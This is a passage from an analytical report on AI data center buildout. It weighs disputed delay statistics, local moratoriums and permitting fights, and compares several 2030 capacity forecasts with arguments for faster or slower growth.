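The 26% is the only figure in the table that measures an outcome, and it covers delays, not cancellations. TMIA, which reposted Sightline's text, describes the 26% as a share of capacity rather than of projects, and adds that another 10% of projects quietly moved their dates.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the headline. Over six months, their forecast for what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5%. They say the two largest builders alone have more than 5 GW under construction. They explain the difference by saying Sightline's list is full of projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

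CloudBurst announced 1.2 GW for its campus in San Marcos, Texas, but planned to open only 50 MW in 2026. Some public estimates count the whole 1.2 GW for that year. Data City's developer announced 5 GW and promised 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site.

The rebuttal is right about the headline, but it contradicts Sightline's forecast less than its tone suggests, because both firms expect projects not yet under construction to miss 2026. A stable forecast may still be inaccurate, and the two firms sell competing data.

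Real projects also fall behind schedule. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late equipment extended that to six months, and installing the power and cooling took longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the work took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast.

### Local opposition and permits

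Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose data center construction in their communities, according to Current Climate's *Data Center Silver Lining* (2026). Opponents can delay a project at zoning hearings, in court, or through air, water and pipeline permits. They can also ask for a moratorium, which stops new construction permits for a set time.

Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans on new data centers by July 2026, and that nearly half of those bills had failed. That month, New York enacted the first statewide moratorium, which lasts up to a year. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* counts 54 local moratoriums that blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Introl is a vendor, and the $64 billion probably includes projects that would have failed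 anyway.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that moratoriums have barely affected 2026 capacity because they mostly cover places with few data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. In Michigan, after months of protest, developers withdrew a $1 billion project reportedly linked to Meta before the land had been rezoned. A project at that stage has little equipment on order and no opening date in the next year or two.

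Project Jupiter is the main counterexample, because Oracle had a customer, money and buildings when the state refused the pipeline route. Opposition could matter much more if it reached the largest markets. Texas had about 8.9 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, and its governor-elect has called for a statewide moratorium. Even there, a moratorium would mostly affect sites due in 2028 or later, unless the state also stopped projects that already have permits.

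### Estimates of growth to 2030

Most published estimates cover all data centers, not only those for AI. BloombergNEF gives two for the US. Its main forecast applies historical completion rates to announced projects, and its upper bound assumes that every AI chip in a sales forecast gets a building and power. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the two differ by 42 GW in 2030, and it also reports an estimate by Bank of America. Latitude Media's *Early-stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts* (2025) covers the consultancy Grid Strategies. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) and TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) estimate growth worldwide.

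| Estimate | Region | Method | Main limit | Result | Average added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, main forecast | US | Announced projects and past completion rates | Power | 118 GW in 2030 | 14 GW |
| BloombergNEF, upper bound | US | AI chip sales | Chips | about 160 GW in 2030 | 23 GW |
| S&P Global | US | Forecast of demand for grid power | Demand | 183 GW in 2030 | 24 GW |
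| Bank of America | US | Forecast of electricity load | New power plants | about 125 GW added in five years | 25 GW |
| Grid Strategies | US | Forecast of electricity load | Utilities' ability to supply it | 90 GW added by 2030 | 18 GW |
| JLL | World | Market forecast | Grid connections | nearly 100 GW added, 2026–2030 | 20 GW |
| TechInsights | World | Announced projects, discounted for failures | Delays and trade disputes | over 100 GW added in five years | over 20 GW |

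Only the BloombergNEF upper bound is meant to estimate a maximum. The others are forecasts of what will probably happen. The S&P Global figure starts from a higher base because it includes crypto mines. Grid Strategies analyst John Wilson thought the firm's 90 GW figure was likely too high.

Even the largest of these estimates implies that growth will slow sharply. If additions of power for AI chips kept growing by 80% a year, as chip sales suggest, AI alone would need more than 700 GW worldwide by the end of 2030, whereas JLL expects all the world's data centers to reach about 200 GW. Either chip sales will slow a great deal or the building forecasts are far too low. The chip sales forecast behind BloombergNEF's upper bound assumes that sales will slow. It implies 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, which leaves about 37 GW a year from 2026, only slightly more than the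 32 GW that this year's chips seem to need.

Older forecasts of the total have mostly been too low:

- BloombergNEF underestimated US capacity at the end of 2025, which was 47 GW, 16% above its forecast. In Texas the actual figure was 20% higher.
- In June 2025, 451 Research forecast 58 GW of US grid demand for the end of that year, and the result was 64.4 GW.
- 451 Research's estimate for 2030 rose from 117 GW in June 2025 to 134 GW that September, according to S&P Global (2025), and to 183 GW in April 2026.
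- BloombergNEF raised its own 2030 figure by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026.

Forecasts of total capacity can be too low even when most individual projects are late, because developers keep announcing new ones. BloombergNEF's list of US projects grew by 101 GW in about seven months, far more than the capacity that was delayed.

BloombergNEF now expects more than enough chips for its main forecast, and power is the tighter limit. This makes a July 2025 warning from London Economics International look weaker. The firm argued that meeting US projections for 2030 would take 90% of the world's chips, which it called "unrealistic", according to Utility Dive (2025).

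### The case for faster growth

Forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their numbers, which is a good reason to expect faster growth. Builders have also become quicker. SynMax found that the median US project in 2025 came online five months sooner than older planning models assumed, and that large campuses no longer took longer than small ones. This speedup is a one-time gain, so it would help most in 2026 and 2027.

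Supply can respond faster than the lead times suggest. Google's chip partner Broadcom doubled the computing capacity of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US builders increasingly buy transformers and breakers from Chinese makers, and that operators choose on-site gas power when grid connections are slow. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Data centers can outbid most other buyers because electricity and electrical equipment cost little relative to an AI campus's total cost and revenue.

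### The case for slower growth

The main argument for slower growth is financial. Epoch AI estimates that AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of world output. Spending that much would require AI to greatly speed up economic growth.

Each dollar spent on chips buys about 30% more computing every year, so new capacity would keep growing even if investment stopped growing. It would just grow much more slowly:

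| Yearly growth in investment | Growth in new computing capacity | Growth in new power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 121% | 58% |
| 20% | 56% | 11% |
| 0% | 30% | −7% |

With flat investment, developers would need slightly less new power each year, because chips improve faster in energy efficiency than in price.

Inexperience could also slow the largest projects. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which total 87 GW. In late 2025, the median project among the 100 largest was 8.7 times the size of its developer's previous largest, up from 2.1 times in early 2015. Most of these projects are due after 2027, so any delays haven't shown up yet.

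The case for faster growth seems stronger for 2027, because builders have already ordered most of the equipment and committed most of the money. For 2029 and 2030, the financial argument against faster growth is hard to rebut without assuming that AI revenue keeps growing at its recent pace.

Slower growth in the world's AI capacity wouldn't immediately slow the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and their capacity grows a third faster than the world total each year, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than chip factories and builders can add capacity for everyone.
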